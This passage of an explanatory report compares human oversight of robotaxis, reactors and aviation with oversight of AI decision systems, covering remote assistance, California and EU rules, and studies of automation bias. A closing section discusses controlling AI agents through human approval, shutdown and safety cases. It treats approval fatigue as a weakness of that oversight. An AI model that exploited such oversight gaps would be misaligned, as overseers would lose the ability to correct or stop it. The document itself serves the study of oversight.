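| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
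| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 abroad | Company says no, but a tool can move a stopped car at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | Only the worst case, 333 milliseconds | No |

Markey's office treats the longer delay to the Philippines as a safety risk. For remote driving it would be, because the picture reaches the driver late and the command reaches the car late. With 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, travels

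13.4 × 2 × 0.25 ≈ 6.7 metres

before even an instant reaction could take effect. But an assistant's answer takes several seconds anyway, and the car is often stationary, so an extra tenth of a second hardly matters.

The objection about licences is better. American traffic law has important rules on stopping for school buses, and a foreign driving test probably does not cover them. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents in local road rules. That training matters more than where the agents took their driving test, but outsiders cannot easily check how well they learn the rules. Markey's report does not establish where the assistant in the school bus case worked or what licence they held.

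Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. For them, as for Germany's technical supervisor, automation bias is probably a bigger risk than a lapse of vigilance. Waymo measures agents partly by how quickly they handle requests, which may encourage them to approve plans without checking them closely.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars request help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said it was not material to judging the system, because cars often send requests when they could proceed safely without help, and usually no longer need it by the time an agent responds. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited an anonymous former Waymo operator who said in 2021 that he intervened about 30 times a day, while Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements for all of 2020. The two numbers may count different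 things, and both are old.

Waymo's staffing does set an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. Its cars made about 400,000 paid trips a week in February 2026. If all 70 agents had been busy every minute of the week, each trip would have received

70 × 168 × 60 / 400,000 ≈ 1.8 minutes

of attention. Remote staff therefore cannot have been secretly driving the cars for most of the journey. But this limit does not reveal how many of those minutes involved a decision like the one about the school bus, and Markey is right that regulators need to know.

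### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

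The car was safer where it had first stopped, although pulling out of traffic is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition. The software moved the car again too soon for a remote worker to assess the scene and intervene. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, the car sent its remote assistance centre a 14-second video that let staff see it had hit somebody but did not include the dragging, the most serious thing that happened next.

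Cruise met regulators the next day. By then, some of its employees knew about the dragging. The DMV later said the video Cruise played ended at the first stop, but Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection may have kept regulators from seeing all of it, and that the employees present never mentioned the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company never got them back. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report that omitted the dragging, and it paid a $500,000 fine.

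Cruise also changed its software so that a car would stay still after a similar crash. As a further safeguard, a remote worker could check the cameras before a car moves away from a person it has hit. That would require live pictures from all round the car and software that waits for the worker's answer. Waymo's agents receive an alert about a tenth of a second after a suspected collision, but its cars are designed to pull over whether or not an agent confirms it. Pulling over avoids leaving a damaged car in fast traffic, but this design relies on the car to detect when it must not move.

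### How many people a fleet needs

The number of staff who are busy at any moment depends on how often the cars ask and how long each answer takes:

busy staff = cars × requests per hour × minutes per request / 60.

If 1,000 cars each need one minute of remote help an hour, about 17 people are busy at any moment. If the cars need help ten times as often, the number rises to about 167. In November 2023 Cruise's chief executive said staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time, which would keep 20 to 40 people busy for every 1,000 cars on the road.

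A company needs more staff than the average workload requires, because requests arrive unevenly. Suppose the requests in the first example arrive at random and vary in length, averaging one minute. A car would wait nearly three minutes on average with 17 people on duty, but about six seconds with 20. The three extra people would be of little use if something made every car request help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo later said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for confirmation to a remote agent. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that responses were delayed and cars stood waiting in the road.

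The California Assembly Committee on Transportation counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company's chief executive to demand that Waymo take its cars off the streets.

The staffing example shows how quickly such a queue grows. Suppose the 1,000 cars, with 20 staff on duty, begin to ask ten times an hour, and each must wait for its answer. Twenty people can answer 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer only once every

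1,000 / 20 = 50 minutes.

A car would drive for about five minutes, wait about 44 minutes for an agent, receive one minute of help and drive on to the next dark signal. Nearly nine-tenths of the fleet would be stopped at any moment, even though every car could stop safely and every agent was working as fast as possible.

Waymo has since updated its cars to handle dark signals better, which is a better remedy than keeping about 150 extra people on duty for a rare event. But the next surge may not involve traffic signals. An earthquake or a mobile network failure, for example, would produce different questions. The phone line is easier to fix, because a few people assigned only to emergency services could probably have answered all 31 calls promptly.

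### California's 2026 rules

The DMV finished a major revision of its rules on 28 April 2026. Both kinds of remote staff must have training and a driving licence, and both must be able to immobilise the car. The first proposal would have required permits for both, but the final rule requires them only for remote drivers, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years and have no penalty points for negligent driving. Germany requires much more of its technical supervisor, who needs an engineering or similar technical qualification.

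The DMV told the Assembly committee that it accepts foreign licences, so Waymo could keep its staff in the Philippines. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit, even though California limits the hours of taxi drivers.

Since 1 July 2026, each company has had to provide a telephone line on which emergency services can reach a member of its remote staff within 30 seconds. This person must know the car's situation, so a call centre that can only take messages should not be enough. Police and firefighters beside a car must be able to reach the remote staff just as quickly through a voice link in the car.

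Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its cars. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. Cars may remain in the area for longer than that, because a car stuck behind a fire engine cannot leave even if it receives the order promptly.

Police officers can now issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Earlier, officers in San Bruno stopped a robotaxi after an illegal U-turn but could not give anybody a ticket. The new notice is still weak because it has no fixed penalty and the DMV relies on the company to forward it. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. Officers do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department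 may never learn of a notice that a company fails to forward.

The DMV's powers are more useful. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it was reluctant to do. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency vehicles in August 2023, the DMV had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. It can now order such a cut, limit where and when a company operates, or require a person in the car. Robotaxi companies must separately satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements the revision did not change, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes.

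Companies must also report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. They must say how long it stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars in the fleet stopped at the same time. But a car that waits 40 minutes for an answer and then drives on would apparently not count, because nobody had to drive it. Many of the stops during the blackout may have been like this, since the committee says the cars eventually completed their trips. A simple improvement would be to count every long stop, along with the number of requests for help and how long each went unanswered.

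### Senate Bill 1246

The cities wanted more. Conklin (2026) complained in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that companies did not have to send anyone when a car crashed or blocked a road, so local emergency crews might have to deal with it. Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, addresses this. Most of the law takes effect on 1 July 2028.

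| Subject | Rules in force in 2026 | What SB 1246 adds in July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote drivers | Permit, training and three years with a licence | Must work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California |
| Emergency calls | An answer within 30 seconds | Enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions |
| Closed areas | Direct the fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | Acknowledge each message within two minutes |
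| Help at the scene | No general duty to send anybody | Immediate dispatch of a technician who can move or tow the car |
| Failure of a whole fleet | No specific duty to notify cities | Tell local authorities at once where the cars are and what condition they are in |
| Penalties | Notices without a fixed penalty, and limits on the fleet | Up to $10,000 for each car that blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes |

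The earlier version was much stricter. It would have required remote assistants as well as remote drivers to work in the United States and hold Californian licences, according to the office of Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's author. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected to that requirement in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. It also objected to requiring at least one remote worker for every three cars and a technician at the scene within ten minutes, whatever the distance or traffic. It argued that a fixed ratio doesn't account for how often cars request help.

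It was right about the ratio, since the bill would have required about 333 people for 1,000 cars, twice as many as the example needs at ten requests per car per hour. Each person would have had about three minutes of work an hour on an ordinary day, with one request per car per hour. The final law instead requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. CalMatters' digest of the bill describes this as a duty about communications, and a company could meet such a duty with good network equipment but too few people to answer requests.

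Dropping the ten-minute deadline weakened the law more. A company must now dispatch a technician immediately, but Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) mentions no deadline for arriving. The penalty for blocking an emergency operation applies only after 30 minutes, although a five-minute delay can be fatal. Companies must record how long their technicians take, and the DMV must publish quarterly summaries for each company, so legislators will have figures they can use to set a realistic deadline later.

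The final law does not restrict where assistants work, so Waymo can probably keep its agents in the Philippines. Whether remote staff may work from abroad now depends on whether they advise or drive, a distinction Koopman considers misleading.

### Federal pressure without a federal rule

No federal standard covers remote staff. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". It cited cars that had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. It warned that it could use its enforcement powers against companies that did not fix the problem.

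NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that emergency crews do not bring "extra people to drive the vehicle off". His agency's proposal to let driverless cars omit the brake pedal would make it harder for crews to move them.

Morrison wants tests of how a driverless car behaves in common situations, and hopes to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends. The transport department's national strategy of 3 September, AV 5.0, announced a first consultation on performance standards for automated driving but created no new duties. A bill in the House of Representatives would require a 24-hour emergency line and an NHTSA rule within two years, but Legal 500 considers it unlikely to advance in this Congress. Markey has also promised legislation on where remote staff work,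 their qualifications and the delay in their connections.

Testing one car by itself would miss much of what went wrong in the blackout, because the failure appeared only when many cars shared the same small group of agents. A single Waymo at a dark signal would probably have passed, since an agent would have answered it within seconds.

### Wansley's proposal and the industry's objections

Matthew Wansley, a law professor at the Cardozo School of Law, proposes rules for that shared system in *Backroom Drivers*, an essay forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. He calls everyone who advises or drives a car from a distance a "remote facilitator" and considers both roles critical to safety. The main dangers he lists are slow or broken connections, surges in requests, and facilitators who are tired or misunderstand the car's situation. According to the abstract in Legal Theory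 Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026), regulators should expose unreasonable risks before they cause harm but let companies choose how to manage them. The tools he proposes are adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing.

California has already adopted the last of these through its messages that close an area. To test how a company handles surges, a regulator might run a simulation in which half of a fleet's cars ask for help at once and one office loses its connection, then measure how long the cars wait and whether the emergency line still works. This would resemble NuScale's trials with several reactors in trouble at once. A company whose cars seldom ask for help could pass with few staff.

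An adversarial audit would look for failures that the company has not disclosed. Waymo paid for an outside audit in 2025. The certification company TÜV SÜD visited one of its centres and confirmed that it followed a best-practice guide written by an industry consortium. The audit is evidence that Waymo trains its staff as it claims, but an adversarial auditor might have sent agents misleading pictures of a school bus and counted how many gave the wrong answer.

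The companies' main objection to closer regulation is that their staff only advise, while the car remains responsible for driving safely. That is a good reason not to impose a strict limit on delay or require assistants to have a remote driver's reflexes. But their work still needs to be examined, because bad advice can lead a car to break the law, as in the school bus case, and late advice can leave it blocking a road, as in the blackout.

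They also object that publishing the frequency of requests would help competitors and could mislead the public. May Mobility points out that companies count requests differently, so their numbers are not comparable. A regulator could solve that problem by defining the measure, as the DMV has done for hard braking, and could receive the figures in confidence. The figures could still mislead people, because a cautious car that often requests help may be safer than a less cautious one that seldom does. The regulator should therefore also collect the number of wrong answers and the length of the waits, which are better measures of danger than the number of requests.

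### A ship's master ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous cargo ships. Its legal working group agreed in 2022 that every such ship should have a human master, however autonomous it is. The master may work from shore if the technology and any crew on board make that possible, but must be able to intervene when necessary. A master ashore has a much larger role than a robotaxi's remote assistant, because the master is responsible for the ship throughout the time in command, not only when the ship sends a query. In June 2025, the IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. A master usually has more time to react when a ship is in open water than a car would allow. But a master ashore can intervene only while the connection works,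 and a ship cannot always stop safely when it fails, for instance in a storm or a narrow channel.

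## What carries over to other AI decision systems

Nuclear, rail and aviation regulators each oversee machines they know well. General AI law has to cover software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers, checks benefit claims and reads medical scans, and relies on human oversight for all of them. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act sets out the main oversight duty, and an older data protection rule restricts decisions made without a person. Both are much less specific than the rules for reactor operators and airline pilots.

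### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own safety laws.

The European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs. The first requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use, with the help of a suitable interface. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the system has met the Act's other requirements. Overseers must therefore deal with risks that the designers could not remove, much as Bainbridge's operators were left with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate.

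The third paragraph divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The fourth paragraph requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure.

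The fifth paragraph is the strictest but covers only systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match could do great harm in those fields.

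Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act places no duty on the overseers personally. This gives them some protection against becoming moral crumple zones, though an employer can still blame whoever approved a bad decision.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in fields such as employment and credit. For AI in regulated products, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028.

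### Decisions "based solely" on automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to other AI decision systems. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

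The word "solely" suggests that the rule can be easily avoided by having a person sign off on whatever the software produces. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, limited this workaround. A woman, OQ, had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

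The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the bank generally would not know how the score had been calculated. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person does not invoke it.

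The result depends on a factual finding about how banks used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A bank whose analysts regularly departed from the scores might therefore have a better argument that a person had made the decision. The case involved two companies, but the same reasoning could apply to a single office whose reviewers almost always confirm the software's output.

How often reviewers disagree with the software is still a poor measure of their work. A reviewer who confirms 99 percent of decisions may be careless, or the software may be right 99 percent of the time. To tell the difference, someone has to check how the reviewer handles decisions known to be wrong.

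The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendment passed, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What a reactor or aviation rule would add

| Subject | Reactor or aviation rule | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The person | A reactor operator passes written, practical and medical examinations and takes an operating test every year | Necessary competence, training and authority, with no set examination |
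| Time | The time available for a credited action must exceed the time required by a margin | No figure and no required calculation |
| The display | Real crews use the control room in a full-scale simulator, with pass criteria set beforehand | An interface that allows effective oversight, with no set trial |
| Human error | Safety assessments of significant aircraft design changes must use realistic pilot response times | Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias |
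| The safe state | Shut down and cooled, for a reactor | A halt "in a safe state", which the Act does not define |

Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because no single review time would suit both a loan application and a medical scan. NUREG-0711 shows how detailed guidance can help reviewers apply a broad duty, and European standards bodies are working on standards that could do the same for the AI Act. Until those standards are ready, the most useful word in Article 14 is probably "effectively", because a regulator could argue that an overseer who has no time to read a file cannot oversee effectively.

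In a brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, written while the Act was still a draft, Walter (2023) proposed testing human oversight and not relying on it if the tests showed that it failed to prevent harm or made matters worse. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* used the Tempe crash to make a similar case. Article 14 as adopted does not explicitly require such a test.

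A test would expose assumptions that easily go unexamined. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists three wrong assumptions about overseers: that they know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that they have "fitting intentions". These correspond closely to the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automation, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm caused by their algorithms. The review predates today's language models, but Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability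 Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes human review as still the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy.

Hiring provides some of the best recent evidence. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés in 1,526 scenarios. In each, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. They chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI advice or when the simulated AI was neutral. When it favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90 percent of the time. Experience of hiring made no detectable difference.

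Participants had little chance of spotting the bias. The researchers had made the candidates similarly qualified, so following the AI still meant choosing suitable people. Each participant also saw biased advice in only two scenarios, too few to reveal a pattern. The experiment therefore shows how easily reviewers follow biased advice, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would catch an obviously bad recommendation.

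*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some used a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and others used a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants were as likely to follow the generic system's advice as the fair system's, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

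Overseers who relied equally on the fair and discriminatory systems may still have relied little on either. In an earlier summary of the project, EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and someone who ignores the advice will still agree with it about half the time when there are two options. Incentives may also have mattered, because participants earned more if the person they chose performed well, and the discriminatory system predicted performance more accurately (91 percent for hiring, compared with 85 percent for the fair system). In interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

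More encouraging evidence suggests that reviewers can correct part of an AI system's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured how fairly recruiters and an AI system treated men and women, using a score on which higher is fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, while the candidates that recruiters selected from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched for themselves scored 0.813, though they may have been filling different jobs. Manual searching after looking at the recommendations had the fairest results.

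In medicine, a mistake is easier to define. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. A product that was wrong 30 percent of the time would be unlikely to reach a hospital, but doctors using a more accurate one would have longer to build up trust before its first mistake.

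*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised the probability of a right decision "by a factor of ten", which presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10 percent cannot grow tenfold. Wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI.

Results from real clinics may differ. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not. The researchers found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and so no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot. But the comparison does not show whether the doctors would have caught the chatbot's errors.

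The evidence on benefits decisions is thinner. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots, when accurate, helped caseworkers answer factual questions. Michigan's fraud system is a more sobering example, because human review left many wrong findings in place.

Reviewers probably do best when they know something the software does not. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, describes lenders whose analysts review unclear cases. An analyst may see that an applicant's income has fallen only because of parental leave, or that the applicant owns property that could secure the loan. By contrast, the participants in Wilson and colleagues' study had only the résumés and the recommendation.

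### Two hundred decisions a day

Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide whether claimants still qualify, and one reviewer has to confirm its 200 decisions a day. In eight hours without a break, the reviewer has

480 / 200 = 2.4 minutes per decision.

Reactor engineers would compare this with the time required. Suppose a proper check takes nine minutes in trials: two to read the claim, four to compare the evidence of income with the software's figures, two to apply the rules and one to record the result. The reviewer has about a quarter of that time. Under the credited-action test, the office could not count this person as a safeguard, no matter how good their training or screen.

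The test needs one adjustment, because a reviewer can save time on easy cases and spend it on hard ones. Spending one minute on each of 190 decisions would leave 29 minutes for each of the other ten. But the reviewer must know which ten need more time, and nobody can reliably find them with a one-minute glance at every file.

The simplest remedy is more staff. After an hour of breaks, each reviewer has 420 minutes a day. Checking all 200 decisions takes 1,800 minutes, so the office needs five reviewers, who would have 300 minutes between them for difficult cases. The extra staff may cost more than the software saves.

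A remedy that takes less work is to check the most suspicious decisions first. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that reviewing the 5 percent of decisions that a bias detector ranked highest identified 55 percent of the candidates whom the software had harmed, while reviewing a random 5 percent identified only 6 percent.

If ten of the office's 200 decisions are wrong and a detector works equally well there, the top ten files would contain five or six errors and take 90 minutes to check. The remaining 330 minutes would allow 36 random checks, which would find about one more error. The reviewer would catch six or seven of the ten errors, compared with about two from 46 random checks. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in a file they check properly.

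The detector also has limits. In the hiring study, the top 1 percent of decisions contained half of the harmed candidates, the next 4 percent added few more, and many of the remaining cases were hard to find by this method. A detector built to find bias might also miss an error caused by an outdated income record. Reviewers may trust any file that the detector does not flag. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* would class this as an omission error, a failure to act because the AI gave no prompt. The random checks are worth keeping because they show how much the detector misses.

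A third remedy is to change what the software may do by itself. The office could let it approve claims and continue payments but require a person to decide every cut. If the software proposes 30 cuts a day, one reviewer can check them in 270 minutes, with 150 minutes to spare. The most harmful decisions would then no longer depend on a 2.4-minute check. Wrongful approvals would still get through, and reclaiming the money later can also cause hardship.

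Whichever remedy the office chooses, it can test the reviewer more easily than a nuclear plant can test its operators. It could add four invented claims with known errors to each day's work. A reviewer who caught all 300 over 75 working days would very probably miss fewer than 1 percent of similar errors. Reviewers would not know which claims were invented, so they could not be more careful when tested, as a reactor crew can be in a simulator.

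If the reviewer fails and the office can't fix the process, the software has to be accurate enough on its own. Part 53 applies the same principle to reactors that need no operator action. The office could still employ reviewers, but it should not use them to justify a higher error rate in the software.

### Where the analogy is weaker

The first difficulty is that many decisions have no safe state to fall back on when someone stops the software. A stopped train can usually wait, but a family waiting for a benefit may miss a rent payment, and a patient's tumour may grow while a doctor double-checks a scan.

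An office can still choose the least harmful default for each kind of decision. Continuing an existing payment during a review is a fairly good default, because an overpayment is usually easier to correct than an eviction. A new claimant could get a provisional payment. Where every delay is dangerous, aviation is a better model than rail, because it relies on sound equipment, a second pilot and practised procedures rather than on stopping the vehicle.

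Errors can also stay hidden. When an employer wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant usually finds another job or keeps looking, and nobody records the error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, gives the example of software that scores video interviews. It lists unfair discrimination as the main risk, but the outcomes it names are the time taken to hire and the later performance of the people hired. Neither would reveal that the software had rejected someone who would have done the job well.

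Bias may be visible only across hundreds of decisions, so no individual reviewer can solve the problem. The organisation has to look for it, for example by comparing results between groups or having a second person decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answer. Appeals are a poor substitute for these checks because the people with the least time, money or knowledge may be the least likely to appeal.

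| Decision | A tolerable default during review | How an organisation could find errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a benefit | Continue the payment | Independent second decisions on a random sample |
| Refusing a loan | Often none, if the applicant needs the money now | Approve a few borderline applicants and see whether they repay |
| Rejecting a job applicant | Keep the vacancy open for a few days | Compare groups and have people assess a sample of rejected applicants |
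| Reading a mammogram | A quick second reading by another doctor | Compare readings with biopsies and later diagnoses |

The lessons from reactors and transport carry over best to the systems in the first and last rows of the table, where reviewers can check a decision against evidence and there is a reasonable fallback in the meantime. They carry over least well to hiring, because people disagree about who the best candidate was even after someone has been hired.

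The number of overseers is another obstacle. The NRC can examine each reactor operator because there are only a few thousand, but managers and clerks who use AI may number in the millions. Licensing them all would be expensive and might achieve little, since the radiologists in Dratsch's study had far more training than most overseers and still followed wrong advice.

Expertise seems to help. In a small breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found much lower odds of automation bias among doctors with more training. Very experienced readers also did better in Dratsch's experiment. As a practical compromise, employers could train and test their own overseers on the system they use, under a programme that a regulator can inspect. American railways already certify their locomotive engineers this way.

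The last difficulty is more fundamental, because safety is only one reason to involve a person. *The Automated State* (2024) describes critics who warn that opaque government algorithms cannot meet basic demands to explain decisions that impair people's rights. Suppose software makes mistakes in 2 percent of benefit cases and caseworkers in 4 percent. A claimant could still reasonably want a caseworker to hear their side, answer their arguments and explain the result. Neither the credited-action test nor an error rate measures whether claimants get this.

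The best reply is to treat the hearing as a separate job with its own standard, in line with Crootof and colleagues' list of roles. A person who hears claimants needs time to listen, access to the file, authority to change the result and a duty to explain it. An auditor could test whether the hearing is more than a formality by checking whether decisions ever change when claimants provide new facts.

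Separating the jobs also prevents an office from using success at one to excuse failure at the other. If its software wrongly cuts off thousands of people, a sympathetic hearing afterwards does not make up for the error. The office also needs to hear anyone who thinks the software is wrong, even if the software is accurate. An office that adds one person and expects them to do both jobs has fallen into the MABA-MABA trap.

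Green proposes shifting the main responsibility from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. The first step closely resembles validating a control room.

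The second step has no close equivalent in the reactor and transport rules, and it could be slow. An agency might also need a trial to produce the evidence, so trials would need their own rules. But public approval suits decisions such as who receives a benefit, where people disagree about both what the system should do and how reliably it does it.

### AI agents

Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, have borrowed several of these ideas. In a 2023 paper on governing such agents, OpenAI discussed human approval for consequential actions and a reliable way to shut an agent down. In September 2026 it called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. If an agent asks for approval hundreds of times a day, approval has the same weakness as the benefits reviewer's job. Stopping an agent is also difficult, because one that halts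 halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than before it began. Developers therefore need to design a safe state for each task, perhaps by making every step reversible. A safety case could require evidence that this works, but it would need independent reviewers because the company writing it would also want to continue training.
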